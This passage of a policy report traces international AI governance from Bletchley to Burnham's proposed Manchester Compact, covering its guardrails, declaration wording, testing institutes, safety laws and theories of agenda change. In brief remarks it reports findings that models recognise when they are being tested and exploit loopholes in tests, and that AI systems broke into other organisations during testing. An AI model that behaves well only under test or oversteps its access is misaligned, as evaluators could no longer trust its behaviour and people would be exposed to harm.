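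Burnham quoted the institute's caveat to MPs, but he was bolder in his own words, saying that the world was at a "tipping point". Two days earlier, he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis about what they were seeing in their research. They know more about this research than almost anyone, but both lead companies that gain when governments think their products are extraordinary.

He also cited a cyber-attack that had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although nobody had yet identified them. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, he said, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown.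 Part of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks. The attack was an example of misuse and doesn't show that AI is escaping anyone's control.

### The four guardrails

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out each in one sentence. The table puts them beside the closest Bletchley clauses, as BusinessLIVE (2023) and Computer Weekly quoted them at the time.

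| Guardrail, November 2026 | Nearest Bletchley clause, November 2023 | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | "Appropriate human oversight" as one issue to address; "unintended issues of control" as a risk | People must be able to detect a failure and intervene |
| Governments and the public hear about the risks; developers are open and report incidents quickly | "Increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | Prompt reports of incidents |
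| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | "Appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" | Someone other than the developer does the checking |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Benefits for public services, science and clean energy; risks from intentional misuse | Very little |

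The first guardrail, human oversight, has changed the most since Bletchley. Governments there listed it between safety and ethics among about ten general concerns about AI, and gave it no special importance. Burnham has made it the principle from which the rest follows.

He has not yet settled how much human control he means. The Associated Press report quotes him as wanting it "at every level" of AI development. If a person had to approve every step, companies could hardly use AI agents to do research. The guardrail itself is milder and requires only that people be able to see a problem and step in. A company could let agents work unattended overnight and still meet it, as long as something raised an alarm and somebody could stop them. Most of the argument over the compact will probably be about the difference between these two versions.

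The second and third guardrails are less original. Governments that signed the Norwegian and Finnish call had already asked for incident reports and independent evaluation, and the smaller group at Bletchley had supported outside testing. Agreement across the whole G20, including China, India and Brazil, would be new. If independent experts are to check a Chinese company's model for its usefulness in cyber-attacks, the G20 has to decide whose experts they are and who sees the results, a problem the smaller group avoided.

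The fourth guardrail combines the benefits of AI with its misuse, which the Bletchley summit treated separately. It gives governments that wanted the New Delhi summit to focus on development something to support. It's also the hardest guardrail to check, because inspectors can't test whether the public is confident.

None of the Bletchley clauses covers AI that improves itself. In 2023 governments worried about what people might do with a model and whether it would follow human intentions, but they assumed that people would build the next one. They wanted to examine models before release, which makes sense if the danger begins when customers get access, but a model building its own successor could become dangerous inside the company months earlier. Evaluators would then need to see how a company uses AI in its own research, which companies guard more closely than a finished product.

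The guardrails do not include a level of danger at which a company must stop, which the companies had promised in Seoul, or an international institution, which Norway and Finland wanted. Burnham also announced no duties for developers in Britain, but he asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

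### How Britain plans to reach agreement

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, so if this is its leaders' summit, the institute had about a month at most from Burnham's announcement to publish them. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He wants leaders to agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

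This plan is better than the Seoul plan for thresholds, because Britain has named who will draft the standards, set a first deadline and will host the final meeting. But the Prime Minister's Office promised only "details" of standards "for discussion", so the institute could meet its deadline with an outline.

Britain also has less freedom at the G20 than it had at Bletchley, where it chose the guests and the subject. The G20's membership is already set and includes Russia and Saudi Arabia, and members normally agree texts by consensus. Five of the 19 member countries signed the September call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. France signed in November, and Britain has to persuade most of the rest.

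In November 2025, at the G20 in Johannesburg, Narendra Modi called for a "global compact" on AI based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, with bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). His proposal was close to Burnham's in name and content and came a year earlier, so India might be easier to win over than its own summit suggests. But the declaration from that summit, held in New Delhi three months after the speech, did not mention transparency, which makes the speech a poor guide to what Indian officials will accept in a text.

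### Trump, and a summit in Geneva first

The largest obstacle to a compact is the United States. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a remark the Associated Press contrasted with Burnham's plan. The United States had also stayed away from the Johannesburg G20 and declined to join its declaration. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, concerns about South Africa as host were part of the reason, so this need not happen again in Manchester. The other members adopted the declaration anyway, so an American refusal would not necessarily prevent a compact. But most leading AI companies are American, so a promise of human control that their government had rejected would address little of the problem.

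Trump's actions have been less consistent than his post. In 2026 his government ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models, agreed a channel with China for AI incidents, signed an accord with six companies and sent the Treasury Secretary to Paris. These steps all suggest that he will act on frontier risk when he controls the terms, but they give Britain little reason to expect him to accept terms drafted by a committee of 20.

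No other government appears to have adopted Burnham's proposal by 1 December, but he had made it only the day before, and his talks with other leaders had hardly begun.

The next meeting in the summit series is in Geneva in June 2027, five months before the G20 meets in Manchester. The Swiss have chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", under which frontier risk could be discussed but doesn't have to be. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention Geneva in its announcement, although a gathering of governments and AI companies would be an obvious place to test a draft of the compact. Geneva would also be open to countries with no seat in Manchester. Finland is represented in the G20 only through the EU, and Norway is not represented at all, so Støre will have no say in the compact unless Britain invites him as a guest.

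## What lasted of the Bletchley agenda

By December 2026, the main terms of the Bletchley Declaration no longer appeared in the summits' declarations. But most of the bodies that governments set up in 2023 and 2024 were still operating, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States had turned some of the promises companies made in Seoul into legal duties. How much of the agenda lasted therefore depends on whether it is measured by wording, institutions, legal duties or priority.

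### The words

The table compares word counts in the first and latest summit declarations. The counts are this reference's own and cover the full texts except headings and lists of endorsers, or 1,135 words for Bletchley and 891 for New Delhi. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not related words such as "safe", "accessible" or "cybersecurity".

| Word | Bletchley, uses | Bletchley, per 1,000 words | New Delhi, uses | New Delhi, per 1,000 words |
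|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 | 15.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 10.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Security | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |

Anda Bologa wrote for CEPA that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety", and a word count confirms this. The declaration also omits "misuse" and "harm". The increase in uses of the word "security" means little, because the Bletchley declaration used it only once, in the phrase "food security".

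One sentence from the Bletchley declaration survived in altered form. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In the AI Impact Summit declaration, they note that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters seem to have kept the older sentence but replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". Diplomats tend to start from wording that everyone has already accepted, but this example shows how easily they can remove its substance.

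A different set of governments can't explain the change. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on a list of 89 New Delhi endorsers, and so is the EU. But India also had to satisfy about 60 countries that had not been at Bletchley, any of which might object to a sentence. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports the Indian government's explanation that it held the text back for a day to get as many signatories as possible.

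Attention to severe risks declined unevenly between Bletchley and Paris. The ministers at Seoul described these risks in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had, but the Paris statement named only risks to information.

Word counts are a crude measure of what governments care about. The Bletchley Declaration uses "control" only twice, although loss of control was one of the summit's two main subjects. A count also can't show which meaning of "security" a government intended, or what that government will do next. Norway and Finland, for example, endorsed the New Delhi text in February 2026, and seven months later their leaders published the call for control of frontier AI.

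### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has kept closer to the original agenda than any declaration. An interim version appeared in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before Paris, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations gives only technical feedback, and the writers have the final say. They make no policy recommendations, but they aim to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before it has enough evidence may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

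The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. Bengio and his colleagues dropped all four in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and quoted the Bletchley Declaration in support. Bengio explained that careful analysis of these risks was especially valuable because they were highly uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new UN panel. The report still has sections on jobs and human autonomy, but the change moved it closer to Britain's 2023 agenda in the same month that the New Delhi summit left frontier AI out of its declaration.

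Some of the findings support Bletchley's choice of subject. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But another finding raises a problem for pre-release testing, the remedy that governments chose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, an institute could miss the danger.

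The 2026 edition names 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated advisers. The countries include all of Bletchley's original 28 except the United States. China is among them, although Britain and its allies had left it out of their agreement on testing. The reviewers still included American companies, among them Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The UK institute still provides nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provides the other five. British staffing has kept the report going through a change of British government and three changes of summit host, but it also means a British minister who lost interest could badly damage the report.

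In his foreword, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and growth, and did not use the word "risk". In the other foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" and described the world's frameworks for managing risk as immature. He also praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company agrees in advance to add certain safeguards if its model shows a certain ability. A few weeks later, his government published a declaration that included none of these points.

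There is more evidence that governments support the report than that they use it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it. Peter Kyle did cite it in Munich when he renamed the UK institute, but he was defending work already under way. The report makes no recommendations, so any influence it had on a law would be hard to trace.

Governments have more reason to pay attention to the UN panel, which the General Assembly created by resolution in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the report informed the UN's July dialogue, to which all 193 member states were invited. Bengio's team also avoids prescribing policy, but the UN may not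 have taken this rule from Bletchley, since the UN's own climate panel has long followed it.

The testing institutes and their network have also survived, under new names. Britain still spends far more on testing than the United States, although *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the American body's budget at $15 million a year, somewhat above the Associated Press figure. According to Stanford's AI Index, which the article also cites, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

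### How safety frameworks entered law

Lawmakers have begun to require the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The EU's AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' large-scale risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, define how much risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This last commitment is close to the Seoul promise not to release a model that can't be made safe enough. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

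California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with biological or chemical weapons and models that evade their developer's control, so it covers both of Bletchley's main dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

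These laws change what happens when a company breaks a safety promise. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, but the developer skips the test to beat a rival to market. Under the Seoul commitments, it would risk a bad grade from a watchdog group. In California, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a court case would also make the facts public. The company still writes its own framework, and California's law doesn't require it to hold back a dangerous model.

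It is harder to tell how much of this came from the summits, and the evidence is best for Europe. In a memo published about six months before the EU code was finished, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the code had built on commitments made at earlier summits, but they gave no details. Two of them were in a good position to know, since Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code and Markus Anderljung helped to lead another. Anderljung was also the first author of the July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. The same people had been carrying these ideas from one forum to the next, so the code might have looked much the same without the Seoul summit, though its drafters would have had fewer company frameworks to learn from.

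The best-documented source of California's SB 53 is local, a report on AI policy that Newsom commissioned. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) lists that report, which warned of "irreversible harms", among the year's events. Newsom signed SB 53 a few months after receiving it. Some companies had also published safety policies before the Seoul summit, so legislators could have taken the idea directly from them. The law's resemblance to the Seoul commitments doesn't by itself show that they inspired it, but they probably made it easier to pass, because a company that already has a framework has less reason to fight a law that requires one.

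The same caution applies to China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese guidelines address the risk of "technological loss of control". Delo reports that China's internet regulator has since called for safety testing and protection against loss of control, and that the government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and nominated an adviser to Bengio's panel, but no evidence links either decision to these steps. Chinese officials may have reached the same conclusion independently.

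The legal duties still apply in only some of the places where the industry is based. Bengio and his colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most efforts to manage risk remained voluntary, and that only "a few jurisdictions" were starting to make some practices compulsory. No federal law in the United States requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, according to Delo, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September neither requires them to inform regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting.

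### The AI100 verdict

The harshest judgment on the summits comes from the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project in which an international panel of experts reviews the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions, including that AI governance is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security", with little agreement among states about its direction. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes the study in one line, describing AI as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

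The study's panel found that the declarations had neither legal force nor normative effect, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cites an article in Japan's Yomiuri. The panel also concluded that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress, that attention had moved from safety to economic gain, and that effective rules would require the United States and China to cooperate. It criticised both countries for treating AI as a contest they must win.

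The panel is right that the declarations have no legal force, though no government had claimed they did. Whether they had a normative effect depends on the meaning of "normative", a word that has been translated at least twice here. A norm can work without a law if people change their behavior because others expect them to. Most of the companies that made promises in Seoul later published a safety framework, which looks very much like the effect of a norm. But the companies made those promises in a text separate from the declarations, and the governments' own plan for shared thresholds produced none.

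The AI100 panel therefore has a good case against the declarations but a weaker one against the summits as a whole. Its claim of no progress is too strong, given the EU code and the American state laws, even if the summits deserve only part of the credit for them. Its finding of fragmentation holds up better. An American developer may have to follow different rules in the EU, California and soon New York, while US federal law requires almost nothing of it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group, which included contributors from Alibaba and Tencent, also saw signs of fragmentation a year earlier. They put more weight than the panel did on differences in countries' wealth, expertise and priorities, though they too complained of zero-sum thinking.

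The AI100 study panel also wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Many critics had dismissed the summit's subject in similar terms in 2023. If the panel is right, the governments at Bletchley chose a real problem but failed to agree on measures strong enough to deal with it.

### The place of frontier risk on the programme

Frontier risk took up nearly the whole programme at Bletchley. Safety was one of three goals in Seoul, part of one of five tracks in Paris, and part of one of seven themes in New Delhi.

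Before the Paris summit, Velasco and her colleagues described three possible scopes for the series. A host could concentrate on governing the most advanced AI, add the opportunities that such AI offers, or add other topics that have little to do with it. They placed Bletchley in the first group, Seoul in the second and Paris in the third. They advised governments to keep advanced AI as the core, because no other forum was devoted to it and because a clear scope helps negotiators. One example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which dealt with little besides phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The New Delhi declaration fits none of the three scopes, because they all include the governance of advanced AI, which the declaration dropped while keeping the other topics.

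*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes the hosts' stated goal in New Delhi as moving the global conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth. Delegates from more than 100 countries attended, along with over 20 heads of state. At the summit, the United States and India signed a separate declaration promising an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute dismissed the main declaration as another round of generic voluntary promises.

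In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues noted that the series had grown in scale and global participation. That growth did not bring more attention to frontier risk, which had received the most at the smallest summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, predicted little progress there on international governance and expected more from smaller and regional gatherings. This was a fair forecast, since leaders who returned to frontier risk later that year did so mostly in smaller groups outside the series, and Burnham chose the G20 for his Manchester Compact.

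### What lasted, changed and lapsed

| Check | Part of the agenda | Result | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control as the subject of summit declarations | Lapsed | Absent from the New Delhi text, but back in texts agreed outside the series |
| Bodies | The UK institute | Lasted | New name, more money, still studies misuse and loss of control |
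| Bodies | The US institute | Changed | On its third name; tests models and also defends American industry abroad |
| Bodies | The institutes' network | Changed | Joint testing continues, with a narrower purpose |
| Bodies | International AI Safety Report | Lasted | Two full editions, the second closer to Bletchley's scope; no adviser named by the United States |
| Duties | Testing by governments before release | Lasted in part | Continues in Britain and the United States, with the companies' consent |
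| Duties | Company safety frameworks | Strengthened | Now part of EU rules and Californian law, with New York to follow in January 2027 |
| Duties | The companies' promise to stop | Weakened | Several companies have retreated from it; the EU code contains a version of it |
| Duties | Shared government thresholds for severe risk | Lapsed | Planned in Seoul and never agreed |
| Priority | Frontier risk on the summit programme | Shrank | From nearly the whole programme in 2023 to part of one theme in seven |
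| Priority | Leaders' attention to frontier risk | Returned | Strong again since the autumn of 2026, mostly outside the summit series |

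## Why the agenda moved

Five explanations are plausible for why frontier risk faded from the AI summits after Bletchley and returned to leaders' speeches in the autumn of 2026. Hosts choose the agenda. Elections changed the governments. Competition and investment meant there was more to lose by being cautious. Countries outside the original group wanted access and a voice. And the evidence of danger was weak in 2024 but strong by late 2026. All five could be partly true, but the order of events helps to test them, because a cause has to come before its effect and a constant factor can't by itself explain a change.

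### Hosts with their own priorities

If hosts decide the agenda, declarations should change when the host does, and anything outside a host's control should stay much the same. The declarations fit this well. Ministers kept the British vocabulary at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, but that vocabulary disappeared in Paris and New Delhi, which Britain did not co-host. India is the clearest case, since its organisers wanted the summit to be about access and the declaration was.

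Changes of host don't fully explain why the agenda moved. No summit host made Britain remove "safety" from its own institute's name. Emmanuel Macron was president both when the Paris summit barely covered frontier risk in February 2025 and when he called a meeting almost entirely about it in November 2026, so something must have changed his mind.

The G20 is a useful comparison because its presidency also passes to a new country each year. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that they never used the language of race or rivalry about AI governance. Presidencies added their own topics, such as education under Argentina and tourism chatbots under Indonesia, but all kept the cooperative language. That is fairly easy to do, because a government gives up nothing by making a general promise to cooperate.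 Still, it shows that a new host need not discard what the last one said. Unlike the AI summits, though, the G20 has a fixed membership, and its past, present and future hosts work together.

### Elections in Washington and London

The change of party in the White House explains the shift in US policy well. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, which a Democratic president would have been very unlikely to do. Within five months, his vice-president had dismissed safety as a summit theme and his officials had renamed the US AI Safety Institute.

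Britain's change of government in July 2024 should have made its policy stricter, because Labour had promised a law on frontier AI and the Conservatives had not, but the law never came. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the new government concentrated on securing American investment and a business environment closer to that of the United States. If they are right, the American election and the hope of growth affected British policy more than Labour's manifesto did.

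The change also began before Britain and the United States changed governments, so elections cannot have started it. Leaders in Seoul put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety on the agenda in May 2024, when Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden were both still in office. France's working groups began that summer, months before Trump won. Policy later shifted again without a change of party, when Trump's government agreed with three companies in May 2026 to test their models before release.

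### The price of caution

Companies have more to lose from caution when the race is close, and governments have more to lose from it when investors can build their data centres elsewhere. If this explanation is right, support for caution should fall as the race gets closer and investments get larger.

Investment in AI grew. Wilkinson and colleagues cite $110 billion of private AI investment in the United States, an expected $98 billion of investment in China in 2025, and industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. Britain had launched its institute with £100 million over two years, and they estimate that a major laboratory spends more than that in a week.

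Competition could explain the mood in Paris, where leaders met a few weeks after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and Anthropic's decision a year later not to pause in a close race. It explains earlier events less well. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts by influential AI executives and found that excessive faith in technology generally became more common after the launch of ChatGPT, although the executives also grew further apart. ChatGPT launched a year before Bletchley, so this enthusiasm was already growing when governments endorsed their strongest warning there. The sample is small and covers executives rather than ministers, but a boom in AI clearly didn't prevent a safety summit in 2023.

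The race with China was still going on in the autumn of 2026, but it did not keep safety off the agenda. Competition seems to limit what governments will impose more than what they will discuss. This would explain why testing with a company's consent has continued, while shared thresholds and the companies' promise to stop, either of which could block a launch, have done badly. The new laws in California and New York are only a partial exception, since they mostly concern planning and disclosure.

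### Access and a voice

Demands for access began on the first morning at Bletchley. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI". The number of countries making this demand might explain the change in agenda, but the demand itself can't, because it was present from the start. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, and most of the newcomers had no frontier developer.

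But ten mostly rich countries and the EU were the first to widen the agenda, in Seoul. Countries outside that group did not generally ask to drop safety from the agenda, either. Kenya joined the institutes' network, South Africa signed the call for control of frontier models in September 2026, and Sierra Leone's leader took part in Macron's November meeting. The wish for access explains what France and India added much better than what they removed.

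Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the two are connected. Many countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and fear of losing access to it makes them less keen on strict rules. A government negotiating to buy chips may well think this way. But a sentence about biological weapons in a voluntary declaration isn't a strict rule, and including one would hardly have endangered anyone's supply.

The wider agenda gave Bletchley's critics at home even less of what they wanted. At a rival event, the People's Summit for AI Safety, campaigners complained that Britain's competition and data protection regulators were missing from Bletchley, according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*. Clara Maguire, whose organisation hosted the event, objected to giving large technology companies a forum to report on voluntary promises. These critics wanted more regulation, but later summits added topics and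 companies without adding regulation, so it is hard to credit their campaign with the change.

### Evidence of danger

Governments might simply have responded to the evidence. In 2024, the worst predictions from 2023 had not come true. By late 2026, AI systems had broken into other organisations while companies were testing them, and Anthropic had built a model too good at hacking to release to the public. In the week before Andy Burnham proposed his compact, the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier models, The Straits Times reported. The National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July.

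This is the best explanation of the return. It applies to Macron, who was still in office; Trump's officials, who had come to power promising less caution; and Burnham, whose party's ministers renamed the British institute.

Changes in the scientific evidence don't explain the shift well. Governments gave frontier risk the most attention in 2023, when the evidence was thinnest. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report presented new evidence about biological weapons, but the New Delhi declaration still didn't mention the danger. Governments seem to react less to scientific evidence than to an incident with a victim, which is harder to ignore than a report.

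### Kingdon and the open window

No single explanation covers the whole period, which is why John Kingdon's theory is useful. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist examined why governments take up some subjects and neglect others. He described three largely independent streams: problems that have caught officials' attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet, which he called a policy window.

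DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the theory is meant for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. That describes frontier AI well. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that specialists may need to prepare a solution before politicians notice the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one.

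In 2023, ChatGPT and scientists' warnings had made the problem visible, and both Sunak and Biden were willing to act. Specialists knew how to build a testing team and how a company might write a safety policy, so governments got both. But specialists did not know how to define an intolerable level of risk, and by the deadline ministers had set themselves in Seoul, Trump was president. Kingdon's theory explains the failure of shared thresholds better than any of the five explanations alone, because the policy was not ready while the politics was favourable.

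By late 2026 the institutes had three years of practice, and the problem was visible again. But Burnham wants leaders to agree his compact in November 2027, so the policy window has to stay open for a year. Kingdon's work gives little reason to expect that.

Kingdon's theory needs some adjustment for summits. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979. He was studying American federal policy, where Congress can pass a law once enough of its members agree. A summit has no such body, and each government has its own politics, so the policy window has to open in several capitals at once. It's also easy to decide afterwards that the streams must have met, so the theory is more useful for organising a history than for predicting the next summit.

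### Finnemore and Sikkink on how norms spread

Kingdon's theory is about decisions. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) examines how states come to expect certain behaviour from one another, which is a slower process. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes three stages in its development. First, campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some states to adopt the norm. If enough do, others then follow because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted.

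Many norms never reach the second stage, which rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its first 20 countries, then spread to about 48 more in the next 20.

The norm Britain promoted was roughly that frontier developers should let outsiders test their models and should act on the results. Britain was the norm entrepreneur, and it worked through the summits and its institute. The 28 countries at Bletchley were about 15% of the UN's 193 members. Almost half of the members supported the New Delhi declaration, but it didn't contain the norm. Only 20 countries signed the call for control in September 2026. By this measure, the frontier safety norm is still in the first stage, while a much vaguer text has passed the threshold.

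It matters which states adopt a norm, as well as how many, because some are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the ban on land mines spread quickly in 1997 although the United States refused to join. That might encourage Burnham if Trump rejects his compact, but the United States is much more critical to this norm than it was to the land mine ban. Any country that gives up its land mines leaves fewer in the world, whereas a country with no frontier developer has no model to hold back.

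A government's excuses can also be evidence of a norm. The American government explained at length why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would not have done if nobody had objected to them. Britain's similar behavior in 2025 suggests that it still accepted the norm it had promoted. It complained that the Paris text did too little about security, and when it renamed its institute, it insisted that the work had not changed. In Paris, JD Vance made no such excuses for the United States and instead promoted a competing standard, under which a responsible government builds quickly and protects its companies from foreign rules.

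### What the technological lead contributed

Britain could convene governments and had people who knew how to test models, but most of the frontier AI companies were in the United States.

Hosting an AI safety summit was very valuable in 2023 because nobody else had done it. It became less valuable each year as other governments began hosting their own and invited more guests. Testing expertise has kept its value much better because a country can't acquire it by hosting a summit. Burnham is now offering this expertise to other governments, but it still depends on the companies' consent.

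The United States could compel its companies, and under Biden's order it had begun to. This power was much stronger than Britain's, but it also gave the United States less reason to bargain with others. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Washington gains nothing by limiting its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. This attitude was already visible in 2023, when Kamala Harris said at Bletchley that American action should be "inspiring and instructive to other nations", according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

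When the US government withdrew its support in 2025, the agenda lost its most powerful sponsor and its only legal reporting duty for American developers. It survived where other governments funded it or wrote it into law, as in the British institute, the EU and California. British ministers also became more cautious, and took the same position as the Americans in declining to endorse the Paris text and later endorsing the New Delhi one. When the Trump administration later returned to testing, it spoke of national security and "super intelligence" rather than using the language of Bletchley.

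The United States' technological lead therefore gave it something close to a veto over whether an agreement would affect the leading companies. Other countries could still raise frontier risk again without American support, as Norway and Finland did.

### A separate track and three hosts

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues identified a weakness in the series. When each host sets the agenda, it has a strong reason to make its own summit a success but little reason to finish what the last host started. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley, so the criticism came partly from someone who had helped design the system.

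| Matter | How the series works | What Velasco and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Competes with the host's other topics | A track of its own, whose members set its agenda |
| Public benefits of AI | Part of the same programme | Another track, open to more countries, with an agenda set by the host |
| Planning | Each host plans its own summit | Three successive hosts plan together from a roadmap covering several years |
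| Choice of host | Decided case by case | Countries in the advanced AI track bid and vote two years ahead, with regions taking turns |
| Records and follow-up | No permanent staff | A small team that stays on from one summit to the next |

The planning rule is modelled on the EU's practice, in which the three governments that chair the Council in turn share an 18-month programme. It might have preserved the Seoul plan for thresholds, or at least made France explain why it had dropped the plan. But by 2026 the three hosts would have been France, India and Switzerland, and they would have carried forward the priorities of recent hosts rather than Britain's.

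The separate track is therefore the more important half of the remedy. It would have kept frontier risk on the programme in New Delhi while India ran its summit on access. It couldn't have secured agreement, because the United States would have been a member in 2025 with the same objections. Velasco and colleagues accept that the main challenge is keeping governments willing, and that no structure can ensure this.

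The advanced AI track also faces a serious objection about its legitimacy. Its possible members are the EU and 15 countries, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. The memo acknowledges the complaint about "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". An outbreak caused with the help of AI would also threaten countries outside the track, such as Nigeria and Brazil, but they could discuss only the benefits of AI.

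The memo's answer is that poorer countries already have a voice at the UN, and that a smaller group is more likely to reach a decision. The New Delhi summit supports the second point, because 90 countries agreed on very little there. The Bletchley summit had already been divided in a similar way, with a broad group on the first day and a small group of allies on the second. Including China and India would make the new group less of a Western club. It would also mean discussing sensitive test results with China, which Britain had avoided at Bletchley.

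### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any redesign of the summits would be enough. In their view, the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and this "cannot be resolved with better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles". They think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. But a crisis does not guarantee cooperation, as the disjointed response to COVID-19 showed.

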